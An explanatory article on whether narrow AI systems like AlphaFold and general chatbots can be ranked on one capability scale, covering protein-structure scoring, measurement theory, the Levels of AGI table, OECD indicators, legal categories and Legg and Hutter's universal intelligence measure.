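# Ranking narrow AI systems and general chatbots on one scale, and what "superhuman" means for a narrow system

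## Narrow systems, general chatbots and the kinds of scale

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many tasks they can do and in how well they do them. A narrow system does one bounded task or a small set of tasks. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, accepts a wide range of tasks stated in ordinary language. It is not obvious that both kinds can be placed on a single scale of capability, or what "human level" would mean on that scale for a system that does only one task. Yet people who compare AI systems often speak as if such a scale existed and call everything above human level "superhuman".

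Narrow systems and general chatbots are hard to rank on one scale. A pocket calculator multiplies four-digit numbers instantly. Stockfish, a free chess program, chooses a move for a given position. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, will attempt a multiplication, suggest a chess move and talk about proteins, and it will also draft a letter, correct a computer program or explain a lease. Someone who needs a protein structure and someone who needs a letter will disagree about which of the four is most capable, without either being wrong.

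### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which living things use about twenty kinds. Biochemists call each link in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what the protein does in the body depends on that shape. Finding the shape of a single protein by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. The paper describes AlphaFold 2, the version people usually mean when they say "AlphaFold".

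AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins, lined up position by position. The related sequences give clues about the protein's shape, because if two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The first stage of the network works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues. Information passes back and forth between the tables. The pair table also has to make geometrical sense. If one residue is close to a second, and the second is close to a third, the first cannot be far from the third. The network therefore revises the entry for each pair using the entries that connect both residues to a third.

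The second stage converts the tables into a shape. It treats every residue as a free-floating rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and then shifts and rotates them into place. The whole network runs several times, each time with its previous output as an extra input.

AlphaFold 2 outputs three-dimensional coordinates for every heavy atom (every atom except hydrogen), a confidence score for each residue, and an estimate of how closely the whole prediction matches the true structure. The confidence scores matter because users usually have no experimental structure to check against. AlphaFold 2 does nothing outside this task, but The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes later work that extends the predictions from single proteins to complexes, in which several proteins bind together. The definition of a narrow system allows for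 a small set of tasks to cover extensions like this.

The user of a general-purpose model chooses the task when using it, by describing it in words and perhaps adding a few examples. Users can also combine tasks in more ways than anyone could list in advance. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. Narrow systems and general-purpose models do sometimes work on the same problem. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) gives AlphaFold's task to coding agents, which are general-purpose models that write and run their own programs.

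### How scientists score a predicted structure

The main test of protein structure prediction is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years. The organisers ask laboratories which protein structures they are about to solve, then give the competing groups only the sequences. Competitors cannot look up the structures because no one has published them. As the experimental structures arrive, independent assessors compare the predictions with them. Assessors may not compete in the part they judge. According to CASP (2026), more than 100 research groups submitted over 120,000 models for about 150 targets in the 2024 round.

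To compare a prediction with an experiment, one lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and measures how far each residue lies from its true position. The obvious summary would be an average distance. But one badly placed segment can swamp an average even when the rest of the prediction is nearly perfect. CASP's main accuracy score, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), counts residues instead. It takes the percentage of residues that an overlay can bring within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and averages the four percentages:

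GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. Suppose a chain has 200 residues, of which 100 lie within 1 ångström, 140 within 2, 180 within 4 and 190 within 8. The percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 95, and the score is their average, 76.25. CASP treats a score above 90 as competitive with experiment. A score of 100 is highly unlikely, because the experimental structures also contain errors.

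Zhang and Skolnick (2004), in *Scoring Function for Automated Assessment of Protein Structure Template Quality*, found two faults in this way of counting. A residue 4.1 ångströms out of place earns exactly as much as one that is 8 ångströms out. More seriously, the score that two unrelated structures reach by chance depends on their length. A GDT score of 40 can reflect a real resemblance in a protein of 400 residues, while in a protein of 40 residues it is close to what a random pick from the database of known structures would earn. Their alternative, the TM-score, gives partial credit that shrinks smoothly with distance:

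TM-score = max [ (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²) ]

Here L is the length of the experimental chain, dᵢ is the distance between the members of the i-th pair of matching residues, and "max" means that the overlay with the highest total counts. A residue in exactly the right place contributes 1 to the sum. At a distance of d₀ it contributes a half, and at twice that distance a fifth. The yardstick d₀ itself grows with the protein:

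d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

This is about 2.3 ångströms for a chain of 50 residues and 6.4 for a chain of 300. With that correction, random pairs of structures score about 0.17 whatever their length, and a perfect match scores 1. *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding*, a comparison of three prediction programs, takes a score above 0.5 to mean that two structures have the same fold (the overall arrangement of the chain).

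### Performance and generality

Performance is how well a system does a given task. Burden treats a task as a collection of instances. For AlphaFold an instance is one protein, and for a chess program it is one game against one opponent. Performance on an instance is the system's average result over repeated attempts. To get a single figure for the whole task, an evaluator must decide which instances to include and how much each should count. Burden imagines that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, could defeat a world champion and yet lose to an amateur. Whether it would then count as good at chess depends on which opponents the evaluator includes in the average.

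Burden also separates test performance from underlying capability. A system that answers 80% of questions correctly is probably better than one that answers 50%, but if the questions were trivially easy, neither is much good. Two systems that both reach 99% may differ greatly on harder material. For a program that solves mazes, one could report the largest maze it solves reliably, which would stay the same if the tester added a hundred easy mazes. This requires knowing what makes a maze hard, which is much easier than knowing what makes a legal question or a protein hard.

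Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. This definition comes from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which sorts systems by both performance and generality. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) A system's generality therefore depends on the level of performance and the list of tasks used to measure it. If a chatbot matches an untrained person on eight of ten tasks and a trained professional on three, its generality is eight at the first level and three at the second. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must master.

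### Four kinds of order

To call one system more capable than another is to claim that they stand in some order. Stronger kinds of order support stronger claims.

The weakest of the four is a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose three programs take an arithmetic test and a chess test. Program A scores 90 in arithmetic and 20 in chess, program B scores 30 and 80, and program C scores 25 and 10. A and B both rank above C, since each beats it on both tests, but they are unranked against each other because each is better on one test. The same is true of the calculator and Stockfish. Pairs can also be unranked within a single field. When the seventeenth round of CASP ended with a meeting in Rome in late 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reported separate rankings for single chains, for several sorts of complex and for estimates of accuracy, so a group can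 lead one ranking and trail in another.

In a single ranking, for any two members, either one is above the other or they are level. The finishing order of a race, for example, shows which of two runners was better on the day, but not whether the gap was a metre or a whole lap. One can always turn a partial order into a single ranking by choosing a rule for trading one test against another, but the result then depends heavily on that rule. If both tests count equally, A and B tie at 110 points. If arithmetic counts double, A wins by 200 to 140, and if chess counts double, B wins by 190 to 130. C comes last under all three rules, so the order partly reflects the programs, but it also reflects the preferences of whoever set the weights.

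A scale with equal steps also lets us compare the sizes of gaps. On the Celsius scale, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the rise from 20 to 30. Both rises are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit, so they remain equal. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees in Fahrenheit. Any claim that AI systems are improving faster than before needs a scale with equal steps, and a percentage of correct answers does not necessarily have them. Moving from 40% to 50% may require answering only some easy questions that the system used to miss, while moving from 85% to 95% may require answering the hardest questions in the test.

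"Twice as good" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, a point at which there is none of the quantity left. Distance has a true zero, so an atom 2 ångströms out of place is twice as far out as an atom 1 ångström out of place, whatever the unit. The TM-score runs from 0 to 1, but random pairs of structures already score about 0.17. A prediction that scores 0.8 has twice the score of one at 0.4, but measured from the level of chance, the scores are 0.63 and 0.23, a ratio of about 2.7. Both ratios are arithmetically correct, so whether one prediction is "twice as good" as another depends on where zero is set. For capability in general, it is hard to say what zero would be.

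### Human performance as a common unit

Ranking AlphaFold and a chatbot on one scale requires knowing which of these four kinds of scale, if any, can order systems with such different ranges of tasks. This can be settled without comparing machines with people. Whether AlphaFold is "superhuman" is a separate question, and the answer depends on which people it is compared with, what conditions they work under, and how performance is measured, regardless of how other AI systems perform.

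In practice the two questions are linked, because a common scale needs a common unit. Protein predictions are scored by the percentage of residues placed accurately, chess by games won, and letters by readers' opinions, and no arithmetic converts one of these measures into another. Human performance seems to offer a common unit. Replacing each raw score with the share of people the system outperforms makes the 90th percentile in chess and the 90th percentile in essay writing look equivalent. Morris and colleagues use percentiles this way and count only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent adults.

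Converting scores to percentiles makes a system's place on the scale depend on which people it is compared with. A chess program that beats 99 in 100 adults who know the rules may beat very few grandmasters. The result also depends on which tools those people may use. Morris and colleagues treat the use of tools, including AI tools, as an open question, and it matters because a person who is allowed a calculator multiplies exactly as well as the calculator. Percentiles are also ranks, so equal differences in percentile do not necessarily reflect equal differences in performance, and two systems that both outperform everybody receive the same percentile, however much better one is than the other.

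AlphaFold is also hard to place on a human scale because GDT_TS and the TM-score both compare a prediction with an experimental result, and neither includes human performance. An evaluator would first have to find people who predict protein structures, and then decide how much of their own software to let them use.

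## Classification schemes and legal categories

In November 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a table that uses human percentiles to compare AlphaFold, Stockfish and ChatGPT. They revised it in September 2025. Its rows, called "Levels of AGI", rate performance from 0 to 5, and its columns divide systems by generality. Narrow systems do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

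| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson, detectors of abusive comments; leading chatbots at short essays and simple coding | not yet achieved |
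| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | the grammar checker Grammarly; the image generators DALL-E 2 and Imagen | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where people do small jobs for pay. SHRDLU moved simulated toy blocks around in response to typed commands. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso".

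A system only has to match an unskilled person to reach level 1, but from level 2 up it is compared with skilled adults. A program that writes slightly better English than someone who can barely write is only at level 1.

Morris and colleagues rate a narrow system on its own task and a general system by the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 they judged leading chatbots competent (level 2) at short essays and simple coding, but only emerging (level 1) at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore placed the chatbots at level 1 as general systems, but also listed them at level 2 as narrow systems for essays and coding alone. They suggest that developers describe this mix of levels in each model's documentation.

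"Levels of AGI" defines superhuman performance as outperforming 100% of humans. It classes AlphaFold as superhuman on the grounds that it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists. As support, it cites the papers that introduced AlphaFold and its database of predictions, but no test of scientists. The definition also covers tasks that no human can do, since any system that does one outperforms everyone. The paper suggests that future systems might have such skills, for example decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

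### Problems with the placements

The level numbers measure different things in the two columns. Stockfish is at level 5 for chess alone, whereas a general system would have to outperform everyone at most cognitive tasks to reach level 5. A chatbot might play chess better than Stockfish, outperform every person at fifty other tasks, and do most remaining tasks no better than a beginner. Its general level would be 1, four rows below Stockfish, although it could do everything Stockfish can and more. Under their table, Morris and colleagues could also give the chatbot a narrow level 5 for chess, just as they gave the chatbots of 2023 a narrow level 2 for essays. Comparing a narrow level with a general level therefore doesn't show which system is more capable.

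The general rating also depends on what "most tasks" means. Suppose a chatbot takes ten tests and scores at the 99th, 99th, 96th, 95th, 93rd, 92nd, 70th, 60th, 40th and 20th percentiles of skilled adults. If "most" means six of the ten tests, the chatbot rates as Expert, because its six best scores are all at the 92nd percentile or higher. If it means eight, the chatbot is Competent, and if it means nine, it is only Emerging. Morris and colleagues leave the proportion open but expect it to be very high and below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and we still regard people as generally intelligent.

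Level 0 in "Levels of AGI" has no performance threshold. A calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person, so it meets the test for level 5, "superhuman". "Levels of AGI" places it at level 0 instead because it does not count calculators as AI. This fits poorly with the first of the paper's six principles for defining AGI, which is to judge a system by what it can do and not by the process inside it. The paper does count simple rule-based programs as AI, which are built much more like a calculator than like a neural network. There may be good reasons other than capability to leave calculators out of a discussion of AI.

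Some placements do not follow the table's thresholds. "Levels of AGI" puts DALL-E 2 at level 3 because it produces better images than most people can draw. But level 3 requires a system to match the 90th percentile of skilled adults, while "most people" can mean fewer than 90% and includes people who are not skilled at drawing. DALL-E 2 might well have ranked lower in a comparison with working illustrators. The paper keeps it out of level 4 because it draws hands with the wrong number of fingers and produces illegible text. In ordinary use, the paper adds, it may only be at level 2, since many users cannot write prompts that get its best results.

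Google DeepMind's publications disagree about the boundary between levels 4 and 5. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes Deep Blue as an early example of superhuman performance and treats the Go programs as superhuman too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also calls AlphaGo superhuman in its domain. The Levels table places Deep Blue and AlphaGo at level 4, one below superhuman. Morris and colleagues may have placed them there because both programs lost single games to the champions they beat. If so, the two levels differ in whether a person can still win occasionally, which a percentile does not capture.

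"Levels of AGI" describes its table as a matrix with two dimensions, which by itself yields no single ranking, and calls the placements approximate. It says an unambiguous classification would need a standard set of tests, which it does not propose. It calls for a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. To show that a system has not reached a level, a tester would only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. These qualifications are a reasonable defence of the table as a shared vocabulary, but they also mean that AlphaFold's place at level 5 is an expert opinion, not evidence that AlphaFold is superhuman.

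Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes several levels of generality for AI agents (systems that act towards a goal over many steps). According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the paper criticises the Levels table for treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and instead grades agents by the number and variety of tasks they master. The criticism also applies beyond agents. AlphaFold and Alexa are both in the narrow column, although Alexa sets timers, plays music and answers questions about the weather, and AlphaFold does nothing similar. Grading generality would separate the two, but someone would still have to decide how to count tasks, such as whether setting a timer and setting an alarm are one task or two.

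### Later ratings and profiles from Google DeepMind

The 2025 revision still gives the chatbot ratings from September 2023. More recent Google DeepMind papers address the current position only indirectly. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for what the Levels table calls Competent AGI (general level 2), a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They write that current models are already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". On that reading, no current model has reached general level 2. Their examples of recent AI work include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in a single batch, so they evidently think the models fall short because their abilities are too narrow, rather than because their best performance is too weak.

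In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris, call the Levels table a first step and propose a way to measure what it leaves to judgement. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. A system would take several unpublished tests for each faculty, and a large sample of people would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. The system's profile would show, for each faculty, the share of the human sample that it outperforms.

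This proposal uses a different comparison group from the Levels table. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have any special skill. A system could therefore score at the 95th percentile for a faculty and still be worse than most specialists. The proposal has no results yet for real systems. Its sample profiles describe three hypothetical ones, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework and a public competition to build tests for it.

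Narrow systems have no obvious place in these profiles. AlphaFold, for example, cannot read the instructions for a memory test. It could be scored zero on all ten faculties or left out, but either way its skill at predicting protein structures would not appear, since none of the ten scores measures it.

In another paper from the same company, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, do calculate figures for real models. "Jaggedness" is their word for a model's unevenness compared with people. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average:

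z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The human average on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary school students, is taken to be 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average (a z-score of 1.99). On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 on the same tests. The average of the two z-scores rose from 0.49 to 1.38. The jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores, fell from 1.50 to 0.91, mostly because the puzzle z-score rose closer to the AIME z-score.

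An advantage of these z-scores over raw scores is that one can average mathematics and visual puzzles without deciding how much a point in each is worth. But the authors describe the mathematics baseline as expert and the puzzle baseline simply as human, so a z of 1 means something different in each, and the average mixes the two. They offer the figures only to illustrate the method.

The formula also handles very strong narrow systems badly. It gives no value for tasks that people cannot do at all, and a single enormous score can dominate the average. The proposed remedy is to cap z, for example at 3, which would give the same figure to every system more than three standard deviations above the human average. The index is also no help with a system that does only one task, because a profile with one entry has no spread. AlphaFold, scored only on proteins, would come out as perfectly smooth,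 while a chatbot with broader abilities would come out as jagged.

### Separate scales, separate properties and a total

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published nine AI Capability Indicators, each with its own scale from 1 to 5. Three cover vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language, social interaction, creativity, problem solving, critical thinking together with metacognition, and memory together with knowledge and learning. The OECD does not add the nine levels into a total. Its experts rated AI at level 3 for language and level 2 for social interaction.

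The OECD's methods chapter, *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, says that about 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts use tests where they exist, and otherwise rely on competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement. They finished the ratings in November 2024, and *From PISA to AI*, the OECD's account of the project, gives the end of that year as the cut-off for systems. The published levels are therefore a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

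The OECD levels, unlike Google DeepMind's, reflect how hard a kind of ability is for AI. Level 5 means that AI can simulate every aspect of the corresponding human ability, while level 1 contains problems that engineers have already solved, such as retrieving web pages. Machines are often superhuman in speed and accuracy at the lowest OECD levels, whereas outperforming everybody is the highest level in Google DeepMind's Levels table. The OECD ratings also describe the state of the art in a field, and an individual system may lack some of the abilities at its field's level. Narrow systems can therefore serve as evidence about a field, but the nine OECD scales do not rate individual systems such as AlphaFold or ChatGPT.

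The OECD regards "outperforms 100% of humans" as too abstract to measure in practice, and suggests level 5 on all nine of its scales as a possible mark of human-level general intelligence. This usefully prevents a high score for language from compensating for a low one for manipulation. But the OECD concedes that its scales use inconsistent human baselines, with some comparing AI with average performance and others with experts. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, a later OECD paper compares AI with the requirements of occupations in the nine domains and introduces an "AI Capability Gap Index". Such a gap depends on the job, so AI may be close to meeting the requirements for a translator but far from meeting those for a plumber.

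In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, classifies AI systems by their autonomy (how far a system acts without human direction), generality (how wide its range is) and intelligence (how competent it is at mental tasks). He classes AlphaFold as narrow AI, along with chess programs, image recognition software and voice assistants. On these three properties, AlphaFold would rate high for competence at its task but low for generality and autonomy, since it does nothing until someone gives it a sequence. A chatbot has far more generality, and may have little autonomy or a great deal, depending on whether it only answers questions or carries out long projects by itself.

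Aguirre is mainly concerned with danger. He wants to keep developers from combining high levels of all three properties, and he does not need to rank AlphaFold against a chatbot to do that. Morris and colleagues also treat autonomy separately from capability, because people can choose to give a capable system little independence. In both schemes, a third dimension matters for risk. Neither includes a rule for weighing autonomy or generality against skill, and it is hard to see what would justify one.

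*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does combine its results into a single score. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten areas of cognition, based on a standard psychological theory of human intelligence and weighted equally. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%. The single score makes it easy to compare chatbots with each other. AlphaFold would score close to zero, because a well-educated adult isn't expected to predict protein structures. That score would correctly reflect AlphaFold's lack of human-like breadth, but it would be misleading as a measure of usefulness or skill.

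### Different standards for "superhuman"

Testing a sample of people cannot establish that a system outperforms 100% of humans. If one skilled adult in a hundred could beat a system, a random sample of 300 skilled adults would still include none of those people about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Beating all 300 is therefore good evidence for level 4 but weak evidence for level 5. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would require about three million people. Burnell and colleagues encounter this problem when they consider requiring a system to beat the best score in their sample, and they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. In practice, a claim to level 5 has to rest on finding the best people and testing them directly, which is feasible in chess but much less so in essay writing.

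Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar for artificial superintelligence, which has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and they expect a superintelligence to do better in a tenth of the time or less. They fix the date of the technology because people who could use any tool could first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem, so no machine would ever count as superhuman. The same difficulty arises on a small scale when a person may use Stockfish in a chess game. AlphaFold is not a superintelligence by this standard because it works in a single domain, but they still call it superhuman within that domain.

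*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, and is also much faster and cheaper. Under the accompanying forecast's definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers the coding involved in AI research but not deciding which experiments to run.

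A program that wrote slightly better code than every living engineer would be superhuman by the definition in the Levels table, even if it took a month over each task and was very expensive to run. It would not be a "superhuman coder" by the *AI 2027* standard, which also counts speed and cost. A system could meet that standard by matching the best engineer in quality while being faster and cheaper. *AI 2027* forecasts when AI will accelerate AI research, for which the volume of work matters as much as its quality. Someone who wants to know whether a machine has found better moves or structures than people can find has less reason to include cost.

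The OECD calls AI performance quantitatively superhuman when AI does something people also do, but faster, more accurately or with more data, and qualitatively superhuman when AI does something beyond the scope of human abilities. The current OECD scales do not cover the second category, though future versions may. The OECD also notes that microscopes, calculators and power tools exceeded natural human limits long before AI. Exceeding human limits therefore does not by itself show that a system is intelligent.

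### Legal categories

Lawmakers have mostly decided which rules apply to which AI systems by sorting the systems into classes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A recital to the Act (an explanatory passage before the binding articles) adds that a model should count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which it learns by predicting parts of that data.

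The European Commission, which enforces these rules, gave a more practical test in its July 2025 guidelines. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But the definition in the Act takes priority. The Commission therefore excludes a model trained only to transcribe speech because it does a narrow set of tasks, even though it produces language and its training may exceed the threshold. The guidelines also list models for playing chess and simulating the weather as examples of excluded models. AlphaFold would be excluded by the same reasoning, since it outputs the coordinates of atoms and does one kind of task.

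The EU AI Act ranks models within the general-purpose class. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A chess program cannot reach this upper tier, however much computation its developer uses or however well it plays, because it is not a general-purpose model. The Act regulates narrow systems according to their use. A program that only screens job applications can be "high-risk" because of its effect on applicants. A narrow system can therefore face heavy obligations without anyone having to decide whether it is more capable than a chatbot.

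In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as protein or DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Presumably the drafters thought a biological model could be dangerous at a level of training computation where a chatbot would not be. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

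## Formal arguments for and against a single number

Lawmakers can put AlphaFold and a chatbot in separate classes without ranking them. Ranking them requires combining results from different tasks, and the combined result depends on how much weight each task gets.

Without further assumptions, one system ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one, a relation decision theorists call dominance. A new version of AlphaFold that predicts some proteins better than the old version, and none worse, dominates the old version. Neither AlphaFold nor a chatbot dominates the other if AlphaFold predicts protein structures better, because only the chatbot can write a letter. Ranking the two on one scale therefore requires weighting the tasks, unless a chatbot comes to match AlphaFold on every protein and so dominates it.

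The following scores are invented, with 1 as a perfect result:

| Task | Specialist | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 0 | 0.4 |
| Essays | 0 | 0.8 |
| Coding | 0 | 0.8 |

If all four tasks count equally, the chatbot averages 0.6 and the specialist 0.225. Now let protein structure carry a share w of the total weight, while the other three tasks divide the rest equally. The specialist's total is 0.9w. The chatbot averages two thirds on the other three tasks, so its total is 0.4w + ⅔(1 − w). The specialist leads when

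0.9w > 0.4w + ⅔(1 − w), which means w > 4/7, or about 57%.

A laboratory that needs protein structures could reasonably give protein structure prediction 90% of the weight in an overall score, while a law firm could reasonably give it none. They would then rank a protein structure system and a general chatbot in opposite orders, using the same test scores.

### How many tasks are there?

An evaluator can also change the ranking by dividing the tasks differently, even with all weights equal. Suppose the evaluator splits protein structure into five tasks, such as single chains and several kinds of complex, and the two systems score 0.9 and 0.4 on each. Five of the eight tasks are now about proteins. The specialist averages 0.56 and the chatbot 0.50, which reverses their order. A split into four tasks would produce an exact tie. Such splits are realistic, since CASP ranks groups separately on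 single chains and on several kinds of complex. A supporter of the chatbot could respond by counting every programming language as a separate task.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, describe a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. One could call its task "social media", "translation", or "predicting the next piece of text", and how general the model looks depends on the label. They measure generality by counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, and concede that this is not fully rigorous. By their count, a language model that offers users only next-word prediction is specialised, however large it is. Most people would call the same model general, because they count the letters, translations and programs that next-word prediction can produce.

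Grouping tasks can also make real results seem to fit one scale better. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses how 16 combinations of a model and its supporting software performed on 5,896 tasks. With the tasks grouped into benchmarks (named collections of tests), a single statistical component accounted for 67.1% of the variation in scores, compared with 32.0% for the separate tasks. The paper attributes the drop to real differences between tasks that averaging hides, though some of it is probably noise, because one task is a less reliable measure than an average over many.

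### Weighting every possible task by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid choosing a list of tasks by including all of them. They survey definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condense them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if it guesses correctly. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

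Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Some environments must count for more than others, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well, on average, when simpler environments count for more.

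A specialist does very badly on this scale. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which earns a high reward in the chess environment but little elsewhere. Chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. They compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of observations, the actions it took after them, and the rewards that followed. It picks the best action in its table 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This learner would play chess badly, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

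AlphaFold would fall near Deep Blue for the same reason. One can treat protein prediction as an environment that presents a sequence, receives coordinates, and rewards accuracy. If this environment takes 100 bits more to describe than a trivial guessing game, the game gets about 10³⁰ times as much weight. AlphaFold would score almost nothing in the guessing game, since it cannot adjust its output to the rewards it receives. A chatbot can pick up a simple pattern from a few rounds of play described in text, so it would very probably rank above AlphaFold. The basic learner with its table might also rank above AlphaFold.

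The formula ranks all systems on a single scale, and nobody can change the result by splitting a task. It also does not use human performance. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially high, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

The score cannot be calculated exactly because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by generating random programs, using them as environments, and testing the agent on each. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that an estimate approaches the true value as the computation runs on without limit.

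A more serious objection is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language (or, in the formal theory, on the "reference machine" that runs the program). Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, which is why mathematicians often ignore the choice. But 100 extra bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the order of two agents can change with the reference machine. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, and add that nobody has found an elegant way to choose the correct machine.

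*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much scores can depend on the reference machine, which sets the weights. AIXI is a theoretical agent that reaches the highest possible score on the original scale. Changing the reference machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and can bring the score of any computable way of choosing actions arbitrarily close to the maximum. AlphaFold, with some rule for handling inputs it was not built for, is a computable way of choosing actions, so some reference machine would place it near the top. That machine would be contrived, and a defender of the measure can fairly say that no one would choose it. But the defender then needs a principle for ruling machines out, and so must justify a choice of weights.

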